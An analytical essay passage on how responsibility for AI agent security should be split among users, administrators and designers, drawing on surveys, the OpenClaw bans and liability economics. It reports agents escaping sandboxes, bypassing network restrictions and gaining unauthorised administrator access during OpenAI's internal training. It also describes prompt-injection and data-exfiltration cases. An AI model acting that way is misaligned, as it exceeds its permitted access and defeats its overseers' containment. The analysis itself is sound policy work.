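The strength of the argument from autonomy depends on who would be harmed. If the office worker's agent pays a household bill twice, she loses her own money. The designer can warn her and set a cautious default, but she has a strong claim to be able to change it. The warning should come early because some choices cannot be undone. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Los Angeles Times that an agent with access to a credit card can read the card's whole transaction history within a second, and that a user who later withdraws access cannot take that data back.

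The company account is different because the money belongs to her employer, so her willingness to risk it doesn't give her the right to. A spending limit on her agent is no more paternalistic than one on a company credit card. With the customer list, the risk falls on the customers, and neither she nor her administrator can accept it for them. The lock on the folder is justified because it protects them, and the administrator has no more right than she does to leave it open.

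The boundary is harder to draw because a worker's private mailbox is full of other people's messages, and agents become more useful as they learn about a user's friends, family and colleagues. Robb could accept a risk to his own privacy, but the man who wanted his keyboard drove 30 minutes and left with nothing. So fewer decisions affect only the user than "my agent, my data" suggests. Users can still decide most of what their agents tell friends without an administrator's rule, because people make such decisions about one another every day and most of the possible harm is too small to justify taking them away. The case for a limit grows with the harm to others, and it is strong for a leaked customer list.

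Sometimes a user's purpose is clear but should not decide what the agent does. Michael and Roesner give the example of a customer service agent, which deals with many people whose goals conflict. They cite a June 2026 report by the journalist Brian Krebs that hackers had used Meta's support bot to seize Instagram accounts. Google Cloud's documentation describes a milder case, in which a customer asks for a refund on an $89 order and the company's rule forbids automatic refunds above $75. The customer's request is clear, but the software blocks the refund because the money is the company's.

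### When the instruction is not really the user's

Giving users authority also assumes that their instructions serve their own purposes. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, an attacker tricked an employee into running a harmful request, which Claude completed in 24 of 25 trials. Checking Claude's actions against the user's intent would help little here, because the employee did make the harmful request. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

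A rule that the employee had set herself, such as "never upload my credentials", would have stopped the request just as well as an administrator's rule, if software enforced it. But someone who can persuade her to run a request may also persuade her to change a setting first. If only an administrator can change the setting, she cannot do so however convincing the message is, and the attacker has to deceive a second person. Central rules have this advantage even if administrators know no more about her work than she does.

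### Knowing a purpose and knowing what an action does

Even a user who has not been deceived may know what she wants without knowing whether a particular action will achieve it. Wang, Li and Tian use the example of deleting all the temporary files in a project folder. They argue that a fixed rule cannot determine whether this is safe, because that depends on how the user works. An office worker may keep a half-finished draft in one of those files, which no administrator would know, but she still could not judge the command itself.

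The decision therefore involves two questions that different parties can answer. Software can work out which files the command would delete, and a designer or administrator can keep the command out of every other folder. The user can then read a list of the file names and say whether she still needs any of them. If the agent shows her only the command, she cannot tell which files it would delete, so she cannot say whether she needs them.

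## How centrally set rules fail

Central limits protect users only if the people who set them choose well. Designers and administrators have more time and expertise than a user answering a prompt close to a deadline, but they still make mistakes. Even a rule that seems sound can drive people to tools it doesn't cover.

### Mistakes by designers

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on agents and related AI tools, including products from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. It identifies which of five established security principles each attack violated.

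| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that violated it (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Information goes only where the policy allows | 11 |
| Least privilege | The agent holds only the rights its task needs | 6 |
| Complete mediation | Software checks every request, without exception | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | Nothing the agent reads or does can alter the security software or its settings | 2 |
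| Human weak link | The design allows for mistakes by the people involved | 2 |

All eleven attacks involved a design failure, and only two also involved a "human weak link". That category also covers administrators who write a loose policy and developers who leave a bug in the checking software, so it does not measure how often users were at fault. In one of the two cases, a web page fooled the agent rather than a person. The table does not count two other attacks as human weak links, although both depended on a user's action. An attack on the coding agent Cursor worked only if a programmer had switched off confirmation, and one on Microsoft's Copilot sent data out only when the user clicked a link.

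The sample is also skewed, because ten of the eleven attacks come from write-ups by one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, who looks for weaknesses in AI products. People don't file vulnerability reports when a tired user approves a bad command. In the broader set of reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, poor user review was about half as common a cause as failures in the surrounding software. Users therefore probably matter more than the eleven attacks suggest, but still less than design.

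One could take the eleven attacks as a warning against trusting designers. Well-funded companies shipped products that let private data out, and their customers had little chance of noticing. But the attacks also show how much only designers can prevent. A Claude Code user could have added her own rule against the "ping" command, but only if she knew that a routine network test could carry secrets. In most of the other cases, she could have protected herself only by giving up the feature or the product. The attacks are therefore a reason to demand more of designers, and to let users and administrators add limits of their own, but not a reason to hand the whole job to users. (Who should pay when a design fails is a separate question.)

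"Could have prevented" also slightly overstates the case. The researchers qualify their own remedy for each of the nine attacks in the paper's appendix. Some remedies would make the agent less useful, and others depend on unsolved research problems. In three cases, the remedy includes asking a person for approval or consent, so it depends on the user's attention, which the designer was trying not to rely on.

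Anthropic's May 2026 account of how it contains its agents describes four risks that it missed, including the late checks in Claude Code and the employee who ran an attacker's prompt. A third involved Claude Cowork, which could contact only a short list of approved internet addresses. The list included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs in order to work. An outsider showed that a user's files could be sent through that address to a stranger's Anthropic account. The software allowed the transfer because the address was on the list.

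Anthropic had thought of the list as a set of safe destinations, but it now sees each entry as permission to use every function at that address. Administrators can easily make the same mistake. If the office worker's company approves a file-sharing site so that her agent can collect suppliers' documents, it may also have let the agent upload files to anybody's account on that site.

The fourth risk came from a conflict between two central parties, the designer and the administrators. Anthropic had sealed Cowork's work inside a virtual machine, which limited what the agent could do but also kept out the software that companies use to monitor their computers. This made it harder for administrators to see what the agent did. They can fetch logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

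Anthropic found that the widely used isolation software in its products worked, while the parts it had built itself failed. OpenAI had a more serious failure in 2026, during internal training and evaluation with some of its models' safeguards switched off. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, agents in supposedly separate sandboxes communicated through a shared service for fetching software and used it to get around network restrictions. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them, and no end user had approved anything. The paper concludes that OpenAI's boundary had gaps, not that boundaries are useless. That seems right, but it also means that expertise alone does not guarantee a sound boundary.

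### Why administrators struggle to write the rules

An administrator knows her company's obligations, but she has to turn them into rules for tasks nobody has listed. In that respect, her job is harder than a designer's.

Suppose the company handbook says "Do not share sensitive customer data outside the company", and the administrator wants software to enforce this. Let *W* be the rule in words and *F* the version that software can check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes, in effect, that *F* is correct if it gives the same answer as *W* for every action *a* in every situation *s* that the agent could reach:

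*F*(*a*, *s*) = *W*(*a*, *s*)

Each side of the equation is either "allow" or "forbid". Nobody can check the equation directly, because the right-hand side is often unclear. For example, it may be hard to say whether an order number is sensitive, whether an auditor under contract counts as outside the company, or whether an agent that summarizes the customer list and sends the summary has shared the data. A language model can estimate the answers, but then the check is only as reliable as the model.

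The researchers leave several problems open. Someone has to define the terms, including which data is sensitive and which sites the company trusts. Restricting how people phrase rules may help software compare the two versions more reliably, but nobody knows whether the comparison would be reliable enough. The translation should also come with a limit on how far *F* can differ from *W*, and it should adapt as the task changes. Existing systems typically use a language model for the translation and do not validate the result.

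Even a well-translated rule has to be applied at a point where software can enforce it. The handbook rule is about customers and outsiders, but the software may detect only a file being saved or a request to a web address. Older systems have layers that help with this: the operating system controls which folders a browser can write to, and the browser, which can distinguish between websites, controls which site receives which cookie. An agent turns a sentence directly into low-level actions, and it can often do the same thing through a mail tool, a browser or a typed command, so the administrator has to cover every route.

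A user who writes her own rules faces the same difficulty, but only for her own tasks. An administrator has more time and can test a rule before it takes effect, but she must write it for everyone. She can write coarse rules, which block wanted actions along with unwanted ones, as the spending caps did in the simulated travel day, or she can leave access open and plan to tighten it later.

### What surveys of administrators show

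Many companies seem to leave access open. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* describes an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, in which 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Most thought that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet only a quarter listed an explicit definition of what an agent may do among their two main controls, fewer than chose any other control. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, the security company behind the survey, says that nobody wants to disrupt a workflow that made the agent useful, so companies plan to lock it down once they understand it better, but rarely do.

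In the same survey, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Both can be true because it is possible to have a general view of data access without a complete record of each agent's actions. If a customer list leaked, an administrator with only the general view might be unable to tell whether an agent had sent it.

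Illumio sells software that restricts connections between computer systems, so it gains if companies worry about access. Such surveys can show what managers believe and are willing to admit. They are poor evidence of how often agents cause harm, as a comparison of several 2026 surveys shows:

- 65% of respondents had experienced an agent incident in the past year, in a survey that the security company Token Security commissioned, according to IT Brief UK's *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (2026).
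- 88.4% of organisations had suffered at least one agent-related breach, according to a survey by AvePoint, which sells data management software, in IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents*.
- 95% of companies had linked an agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident, in a survey by the security company Trellix that Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) covers.
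- 98% had experienced a disruptive agent incident, according to Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), a study that the security company Rubrik supported.

Definitions probably explain much of the spread. Trellix's figure, for example, includes any linked incident, however minor.

Comparisons within one survey are more useful, and they suggest that administrators' confidence is a poor guide to their security. In AvePoint's survey, 72% of those who were "very confident" that they could prevent unauthorised AI access to data had suffered such an incident in the past year, as had 62% of the "extremely confident". SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders for the security company Cequence. In that survey, 94% were confident that their agents had no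 more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure it. Users also overestimate how well they understand their agents.

Administrators also hand difficult decisions back. In the Token Security survey, run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, only 11% of respondents said their organisation automatically blocks an agent's action when it exceeds its scope, while 38% said a person has to approve it. That person may be no more attentive than the users in the approval experiments.

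Some of this looseness is not the administrators' choice. Ordman (2026), in *Delinea Report Finds 90% of Organizations Pressure Security Teams*, reports that nine in ten organisations press their security staff to loosen identity controls for AI projects. Delinea sells those controls, so the exact figure deserves some scepticism, but the pressure is real. Administrators who answer to impatient managers face the same deadlines that make users careless.

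### Why people work around rules

Employees were working around security rules long before AI agents. *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), by Anne Adams and Martina Angela Sasse, examined how people handled passwords at work, using 139 questionnaire replies and 30 interviews. It found that the rules often asked for something people could not do, such as remembering many passwords that changed frequently, so staff wrote passwords down or chose weak ones. Staff who worked in groups shared passwords because individual ones did not suit how they worked. Security departments tended to see staff as careless.

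Adam Beautement, Sasse and Mike Wonham developed the idea in *The Compliance Budget* (2008), after interviewing 17 employees of two large companies. They argue that an employee will put up with only so much effort for the sake of the organisation's security. As a simplified formula, if *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the costs to her of obeying each rule and *B* is her budget, she keeps complying while

*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ ≤ *B*

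Suppose, as a simplification, that the office worker will tolerate 30 minutes of security work a week. Her current rules take 20 minutes, and a new one that makes her confirm every outside address takes 15. That is five minutes more than she will tolerate, so she will start skipping steps, perhaps ones required by an older and more important rule. A new rule can therefore reduce security even if it is sensible by itself. A rule that blocks only things nobody needs to do takes none of her time, which is a good reason for administrators to block only those things.

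#### Unapproved AI at work

Recent surveys fit this account, although most cover AI tools in general and so include people who only paste text into a chatbot. The security company BlackFog surveyed 2,000 people in the UK and the US in November 2025. According to Rowe's *Risks of ‘Shadow AI’*, 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if their employer offered no approved option. A more relevant figure for agents is that 51% had connected AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval.

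Estimates of how many people use unapproved AI vary widely. A Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees found that between a fifth and a third used AI outside the IT department's control, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* (2026). Hale's *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (2026) reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. A ban would not end this use. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* (2026) describes a survey by the IT company TrustedTech in which nearly a third of employees said they would keep using AI tools even if the rules prohibited it and they risked discipline. Respondents gave the lack of a suitable approved tool as one reason.

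TrustedTech also found that 65% of senior decision-makers used unapproved AI, compared with 31% of other employees. These managers do not necessarily configure agents, but they oversee teams and help write policy, so it is hard to blame workarounds on ignorance among junior staff. An employee who chooses to break a rule bears some responsibility, but if many people break the same rule to do their ordinary work, the person who wrote it has probably failed too.

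Central rules often fail without anyone breaking them, because administrators can't set sensible limits for agents they don't know exist. Employees build these agents inside products the company already uses, such as project trackers and customer databases. The agents often run on their creator's credentials, so the logs show the employee and not the agent. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports data from the customers of Nudge Security, which sells software for finding unapproved tools. Among organisations with any agents, the median had seven, and more than half had agents on at least two platforms. Nudge's customers are not a random sample, since they bought a product for finding such tools, but the counts come from their systems and so don't depend on managers' memories or wishful thinking.

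### OpenClaw and the bans

People can use OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's mail, without an administrator to set rules for it. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it in November 2025 as free software that people run on their own computers. Users choose the language model, connect their accounts and decide what the agent may do. "The only rule is that it has no rules," Ben Seri of the security company Zafran told Fortune (2026).

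Employers quickly restricted OpenClaw. A Meta executive warned his team that they could be fired for running it on their usual work laptops, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. The OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026) records that the South Korean companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun banned it in February 2026. In March, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received warnings against installing it on office computers. Some notices banned it and others required prior approval, according to The Straits Times' *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*. At about the same time, a district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan for developing OpenClaw applications.

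It is hard to say whether the bans worked, since none of the sources cited here measures how many employees obeyed them. By September, OpenClaw had lost much of its popularity in China, and more copies were in use in the US. But *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) attributes the decline largely to how hard OpenClaw was to set up and how much it cost to run.

Massive, a company that provides internet proxy services, took a more promising course. Its co-founder Jason Grad warned all 20 employees off OpenClaw on 26 January, before any of them had installed it. According to extracts from the Wired report posted on SoylentNews, Massive then tested the agent on isolated cloud machines and built a product for it, while still keeping unprotected copies off its systems. A temporary ban is easier to respect when someone is working on a safe way to lift it. The head of a larger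 software company saw no need for a special ban, because its work computers run only about 15 approved programs and should block everything else. Software enforces this central rule, but only on machines the company controls. An employee could still connect her work mail to an agent on her home computer, unless the mail system blocks the connection.

OpenClaw does not make a good case for leaving security to users either. Users who escaped their administrators' rules had to secure the software themselves, and many did it badly. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that many people had exposed its control panel to the internet, where strangers could get in if it was badly configured. Even the project's security adviser, Jamieson O'Reilly, said he would not give an OpenClaw agent unrestricted access to his business, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*.

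### How far mistakes and repairs spread

A mistake in a centrally set rule affects everyone the rule covers. In the 2025 Salesloft Drift breach, attackers stole access tokens that customers had granted to one AI chat tool and used them to take data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce systems. If each person had set their own rules, fewer would probably have made the same mistake at once.

Suppose 10,000 people use an agent, and whoever sets a certain rule has a 1% chance of getting it dangerously wrong. If each user sets it separately, about 100 of them will be exposed, give or take ten. If the designer sets it for everyone, there is a 99% chance that nobody will be exposed and a 1% chance that all 10,000 will. The average is 100 either way, but central control concentrates the risk in a rare disaster. That is worse if the harm grows faster than the number of victims, as it might if all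 the country's banks used the same agent. A shared rule also gives attackers a reason to put far more effort into finding a mistake in it.

A designer can fix a mistake for all users at once. If it takes ten days to find and fix the central mistake, the expected exposure is 1% of 10,000 people for ten days, or 1,000 person-days. If the 100 users who made their own mistakes each take 60 days to notice, the total is 6,000 person-days. These numbers are invented, but a gap in this direction is plausible. When Anthropic learned that files could leave Cowork through an approved address, it changed the software to reject requests that did not carry the session's own token, and no user had to understand the problem. China's official guidelines for OpenClaw, by contrast, call for each user to install the latest version, grant minimal permissions and limit the agent's exposure to the internet, according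 to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

The arithmetic also overstates how independent users' mistakes are. Users see the same defaults and prompts, and they get tired in the same way. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command, so leaving the decision to individuals did little to spread the risk.

A fast repair depends on somebody finding the mistake, and it cannot bring back data that has already leaked. Outsiders could report several of Anthropic's flaws because many people use and test the same product, and because Anthropic has published the code of Claude Code's sandbox. An administrator's mistakes affect only one company, but they may last much longer because no outside researcher will read her rules. If she has left the customer folder open to every agent in the office, no outsider may notice until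 an agent sends the customer list to a stranger.

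## Whether responsibility should follow the power to prevent harm

Designers, administrators and users all make mistakes, so comparing their mistakes does not settle who should be responsible when an agent does harm. A common answer is that responsibility should follow the power to prevent the harm. The moral argument for this is that nobody should have to answer for what they could not foresee or prevent. The economic argument is that the loss should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to avoid it. The moral argument is mainly about who should answer for the harm afterwards and the economic one about who should bear the loss, so they can point to different people.

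### What a person can be expected to prevent

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle excuses people for what they do under compulsion or in ignorance of the facts, unless the ignorance is their own fault. Applied to agents, this gives an ability condition. A person should answer for a harm only if she

1. could reasonably have foreseen that kind of harm, and
2. could have prevented it by doing something one could reasonably ask of her.

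The words "that kind" matter. No designer can foresee every planted instruction, but any designer can foresee that somebody will plant one.

The condition excludes people who could not have prevented the harm, but meeting it is not enough to make someone responsible. If a colleague at the next desk happened to see the office worker's agent attach the customer list, she could have stopped it, but that alone would not make her responsible for the leak. She would also need to have a duty to act, arising from her job, a promise or the law.

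People can also lose the power to prevent a harm through their own earlier choice. Aristotle's example is the drunk, who could have avoided getting drunk. A programmer who turns off permission checks cannot stop a bad command, but he chose to be in that position. Simon Willison admits to a habit of running Claude Code this way, and he has written about the danger for years, so he could hardly claim he didn't know about it. A beginner who copied the setting from an online tutorial would have a better excuse.

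### The warning to Cowork users

Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a "research preview" on 12 January 2026. Its help page advised users to keep sensitive files such as financial documents away from the agent, to limit it to websites they trusted, and to monitor it for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison (2026) objected in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* that it was not "fair to tell regular non-programmer users" to watch for such actions.

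Anthropic had a reasonable case. It told users plainly that agent safety was still under development, and users decided which folders and services the agent could reach. It had also built protections that users did not have to operate, including a sandbox and a short list of permitted internet addresses. Willison credited the company for the sandbox and its honesty, since no designer can guarantee that a future attack will fail.

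Some of the advice meets the ability condition better than the rest. An office worker can decide not to connect a folder of bank statements, and she understands that the agent then can't help with her accounts. She can also limit the agent to trusted sites, though this protects her less than it seems to, because strangers can post text on sites she trusts. Spotting an injection while the agent works is harder for her. Anthropic does not expect office workers to judge Cowork's commands, and someone who cannot judge a command cannot tell that it is suspicious.

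Two days after the launch, the security company PromptArmor revealed the leak, which went through Anthropic's own approved address, where even an expert would have had little reason to suspect it. According to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork*, researchers had found the same weakness in Claude Code in October 2025, and PromptArmor said Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. PromptArmor also complained that Anthropic warned people against sharing sensitive files while encouraging them to let Cowork organise their desktops.

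In this case, Anthropic could foresee the harm and prevent it, and a typical user could do neither. Anthropic later closed the route, but a copy of its help page from 10 February still told users to monitor for suspicious actions. Such a warning is fine as information, but it becomes unfair if the company, or anyone else, later blames a user for failing to notice an attack.

### The cheapest avoider

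The legal scholar Guido Calabresi set out the economic argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He proposed that accident law should aim both to be just and to minimise the sum of the harm from accidents, the cost of preventing them, and the cost of running the legal system. If either of two parties could prevent an accident, the law should place the loss on the one who could do so at the lower cost, whom he called the cheapest cost avoider.

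Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would agree beforehand that whoever could prevent an accident most cheaply should do so, and the others would pay for it. A million users cannot each negotiate with a designer about every possible leak, so a court or legislature has to assign responsibility by guessing what the parties would have agreed.

A judge may not know what prevention costs, so Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, ask an easier question: which party is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison? For AI agents, that will often be the designer. According to the legal publication Lawfare, developers choose the training, model design and safeguards, and can spread the cost through their prices. Axios' *Making companies liable could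 rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a financial incentive to look for risks before release instead of after somebody is hurt.

#### A worked example

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees who use agents, and each employee reviews 20 permission prompts a day at 10 seconds each. The reviews take about 55.6 hours of work a day, which costs about $556,000 a year at $40 an hour and 250 working days.

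An administrator could instead set a boundary that keeps agents away from the most sensitive files and unknown addresses. If this takes her 600 hours a year at $80 an hour, it costs $48,000. The boundary will also block some legitimate work. If each employee loses 15 minutes a month, that adds 3,000 hours, or $120,000.

Suppose the agents would cause $1 million of harm a year without any protection. Suppose also that the employees' reviews alone would stop 60% of it, about the rate at which participants in Yan's experiment blocked overreach when every action needed their approval, and that the boundary alone would stop 50%. If the company uses both, assume that reviews stop 60% of the harm the boundary lets through.

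| Arrangement | Cost of time and lost work | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Employees review 20 prompts a day | $556,000 | $400,000 | $956,000 |
| Administrator's boundary | $168,000 | $500,000 | $668,000 |
| Boundary and 20 prompts a day | $724,000 | $200,000 | $924,000 |
| Boundary and 2 well-chosen prompts a day | $224,000 | $200,000 | $424,000 |

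The employees stop more harm than the administrator, but their reviews cost so much that the company saves only $44,000. The administrator is the cheaper avoider unless her boundary stops less than about 21% of the harm. The best arrangement uses both, with employees answering only the few prompts that the boundary cannot settle. This optimistically assumes that the two remaining prompts cover all the harmful requests that 20 would have covered.

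These figures are invented, and the ranking depends on how much harm the agents would cause. If the harm were $10 million instead of $1 million, review would cost $4.6 million in total and the boundary $5.2 million, so the employees would become the cheaper avoiders despite the 56 hours a day that review takes. The two totals are equal when the harm is about $3.9 million. Looking only at who spends least on prevention is therefore a mistake. A designer who built the same boundary once for thousands of companies would spend less per company than any administrator, but would also know less about which files each company needs to protect.

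### What users' attention costs

Security advice often ignores the time it takes to follow. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that users who ignore such advice are usually behaving rationally, because following it would take time worth more than they lose to attacks. He valued the time of the 180 million American adults then online at twice the minimum wage, which made one minute a day from each of them worth $15.9 billion a year. He put the country's direct losses from phishing, in which fake websites steal passwords, at $60 million a year. If all those adults spent a minute a day checking web addresses, their time would be worth about 265 times what the criminals took.

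He also gives a calculation that can be applied to agents. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours clearing up, the average user loses six minutes a year. Advice that takes more than about one second a day to follow wastes more time than the attack. The employees in the worked example spend 200 seconds a day on prompts, or nearly 14 hours a year. By this measure, reviewing prompts would take more time than it saved even if they all fell victim every year.

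The comparison may understate the benefit of precautions, because the $60 million is what criminals took while banks and many users were already taking them. Losses might have been far higher if nobody had. Hours spent clearing up are also a poor measure of the harm from a leaked customer list, which is worst for people who never used the agent. Herley accepts that most security advice has some benefit, but he objects that advisers treat users' time as if it had no value. A designer who adds another prompt makes the same mistake unless somebody measures how much of users' time it takes.

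Some users also had little to gain from being careful because they did not bear the loss. US rules limited a customer's liability for an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if she reported it within two days of discovering it, even if she had been negligent. Users also have little incentive to prevent harm that falls on strangers. Anderson observes in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that people will pay to protect their own computers but hardly anything to stop those computers from being used against others. Similarly, if the office worker loses nothing when her agent leaks the customer list, she has little self-interested reason to use the agent carefully.

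### Cash machines

If the economic argument is right, security should improve when losses fall on the party that can prevent them. Schneier (2005), in *Economics of Information Security*, argues that many security failures happen because the people who could protect a system do not bear the losses when it fails. Cash machines are the standard example, but the evidence from them is less clear than people who cite it usually admit.

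When an American customer denied making a withdrawal, her bank had to refund the money unless it could prove that she was cheating. This followed Judd v. Citibank, in which the judge held that the bank could not simply assert that its systems were infallible. British banks did make that claim, and Ross Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) describes how they told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying, mistaken, or the victims of dishonest relatives. One bank had a policeman prosecuted after he queried six withdrawals totalling £460. The court convicted him, and an appeal court later overturned the conviction.

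The British customers failed the ability condition. A fault could lie in the card, the machine, the network or the bank's own staff, and customers could not find out which. The banks also had little reason to look. A government minister said in June 1992 that errors affected at most two withdrawals out of the three million made each day. Under pressure from a lawsuit, that figure was revised to 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000, then 1 in 34,000. Anderson's own guess was 1 in 10,000. He points out that branches turned complaints away, so the banks had no central record that could show patterns of fraud.

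Customers' false claims cost the average American bank an estimated $15,000 a year, although British bankers predicted that the American rule would bring an avalanche of such claims.

The comparison so far fits the economic argument, but Anderson was surprised to find that British banks protected customers' PINs with special tamper-resistant hardware, while most American banks, which bore the losses, used ordinary software (*Liability and Computer Security*, 1994). He concluded that the British banks bought the hardware largely so that they could point to it in disputes. American banks, which could not use it that way, spent money on cameras in high-risk cities that could show who had made a withdrawal.

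In *Security Economics* (2012), Anderson recalls that he was still puzzled years later that American banks spent less on security than British ones. The economist Hal Varian suggested that British banks, shielded from the losses, had grown careless and let fraud spread. He may well be right, but the comparison covers only two countries, which also had different courts and criminals, and the papers contain no like-for-like measure of fraud. Anderson was an expert for the customers suing the British banks, so he had unusual access to evidence but also a side in the dispute. The case is good evidence that liability changes what companies spend security money on, but weaker evidence that it makes them spend more.

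### Office macros

A more recent case shows what a designer can do with a default. Criminals used to e-mail Word and Excel files containing malicious macros, small programs inside a document. Office disabled the macros until the user clicked an "Enable Content" button, and criminals wrote the documents to persuade people to click it. From 2016, administrators could remove that choice, but the attacks remained common.

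In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default and would no longer offer the button for enabling them. Users could still unblock a file, but they had to find the setting in the file's properties. Microsoft suspended the change in early July after customers complained, then resumed it later that month.

The security company Proofpoint reported that criminals' use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. The fall came before the new default setting had reached most users, so it is hard to say how much the default itself achieved. Criminals seem to have reacted to the announcements, including an earlier one about an older type of Excel macro. They also changed methods, and Proofpoint saw their use of compressed files, disk images and shortcuts rise by nearly 175% over the same period. These figures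 cover only the attacks that Proofpoint observed, and they don't measure how many computers criminals infected.

The case still supports the idea of a cheapest avoider, since Microsoft changed one setting and criminals abandoned macro attacks, which years of warnings had not stopped. It provides no evidence about liability, because nobody made Microsoft pay for the attacks.

### Payment fraud in Britain

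The best evidence on liability comes from authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money, for example to a seller who does not exist. The victim approves the payment, much as a user might wrongly approve an AI agent's request for permission. Some British firms used to refund victims under a voluntary code. Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse consumers up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. Firms may deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who failed to take enough care.

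The regulator commissioned an evaluation of the first year, Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). Compared with 2023:

- the value of these scams was about 21% lower, or £73 million a year
- the number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month, though small scams rose again in mid-2025
- the share of losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%
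- firms spent an extra £44–56 million a year, mostly on preventing fraud

Subtracting the firms' costs from the fall in fraud gives a net benefit of £17–29 million a year.

The rule applied to every firm at once, so there is no comparison group. Frontier Economics instead looked at which firms improved. Receiving firms had little financial reason to stop criminals from using their accounts until the rule gave them one. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by 52–94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. In interviews, firms also said the rule had prompted or sped up their new controls.

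This is consistent with liability working, but doesn't prove it. Firms with unusually high fraud in one year tend to have less the next year whatever the rules are. Many firms also said they were acting to keep customers' trust or because scams were becoming more sophisticated. But fraud might have grown without the rule, in which case the benefit is larger than the estimate.

Some of the fraud probably moved to international payments, which the rule does not cover. Losses from scams involving those payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused that entire £39 million rise, the benefit shrinks to £34 million, which is less than the firms spent. Nobody knows how much of the rise the rule caused, and the fall in domestic fraud may be nearer £91 million once victims have reported the slower scams. Making firms liable probably reduced the fraud they were liable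 for, but whether it was worth the money is less clear than it appears from the headline figure.

### When both sides have to take care

The cheapest-avoider principle works best when one party could prevent the harm alone. Often an agent is safe only if the designer builds a sound sandbox and the user connects the right folder. Let *x* be the designer's care and *y* the user's, *c*(*x*) and *k*(*y*) what their care costs them, and *d*(*x*, *y*) the expected harm. The aim is then to choose both *x* and *y* to minimise

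*c*(*x*) + *k*(*y*) + *d*(*x*, *y*)

If the designer pays for all the harm, the user gains nothing from being careful, so in theory she takes no care. Schäfer and Schönenberger show that under a fixed split both parties take too little care, because a party that bears half the harm saves only 50 pence for every pound of harm it prevents. Britain's equal division between payment firms has this weakness, although it greatly improved the incentives of receiving firms that had paid nothing.

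The usual remedy is to make the designer liable unless the user fell below a set standard of care. This gives the user a reason to be careful, since she could otherwise lose her right to compensation, and gives the designer one too, since he must compensate careful users for their losses. The remedy depends on setting the standard correctly, and the moral argument helps by implying that the standard should require only what an ordinary user can do.

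The British standard for payments mostly passes this test. Customers have to take account of relevant warnings, report a suspected scam promptly, answer their firm's questions and agree to a police report if asked. They do not have to recognise a fraudster's account. Under a comparable standard for agents, a user might have to choose folders sensibly, leave protections switched on unless she understands them, and report trouble quickly, but she would not have to watch for signs of prompt injection.

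### Whether protection makes users careless

A standard of care is pointless if companies cannot apply it. British payment firms had warned that guaranteed refunds would encourage false claims, and Payment Expert (2026) reports that critics still call the refund scheme an "expensive refund mechanism" that fails to stop scams at their source.

The data so far show little sign of carelessness. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms rejected 3% of claims for lack of care in the first 18 months, and 2% in the first quarter of 2026. Confirmed false claims made up 0.2% of the total in the evaluation.

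Rejections are an indirect measure, however, because they depend on what firms can prove. Some firms told Frontier Economics that the exception was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless, and a few suspected a rise in false claims but could not prove it. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims for lack of care while others rejected none, and their customers are unlikely to have differed that much.

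Moreover, a January 2025 survey found that only 24% of consumers knew about the policy. People are unlikely to take more risks because of a refund they have never heard of. The British data therefore cannot show how people would behave under a guarantee that everybody knew about, such as one a designer advertised with its agent.

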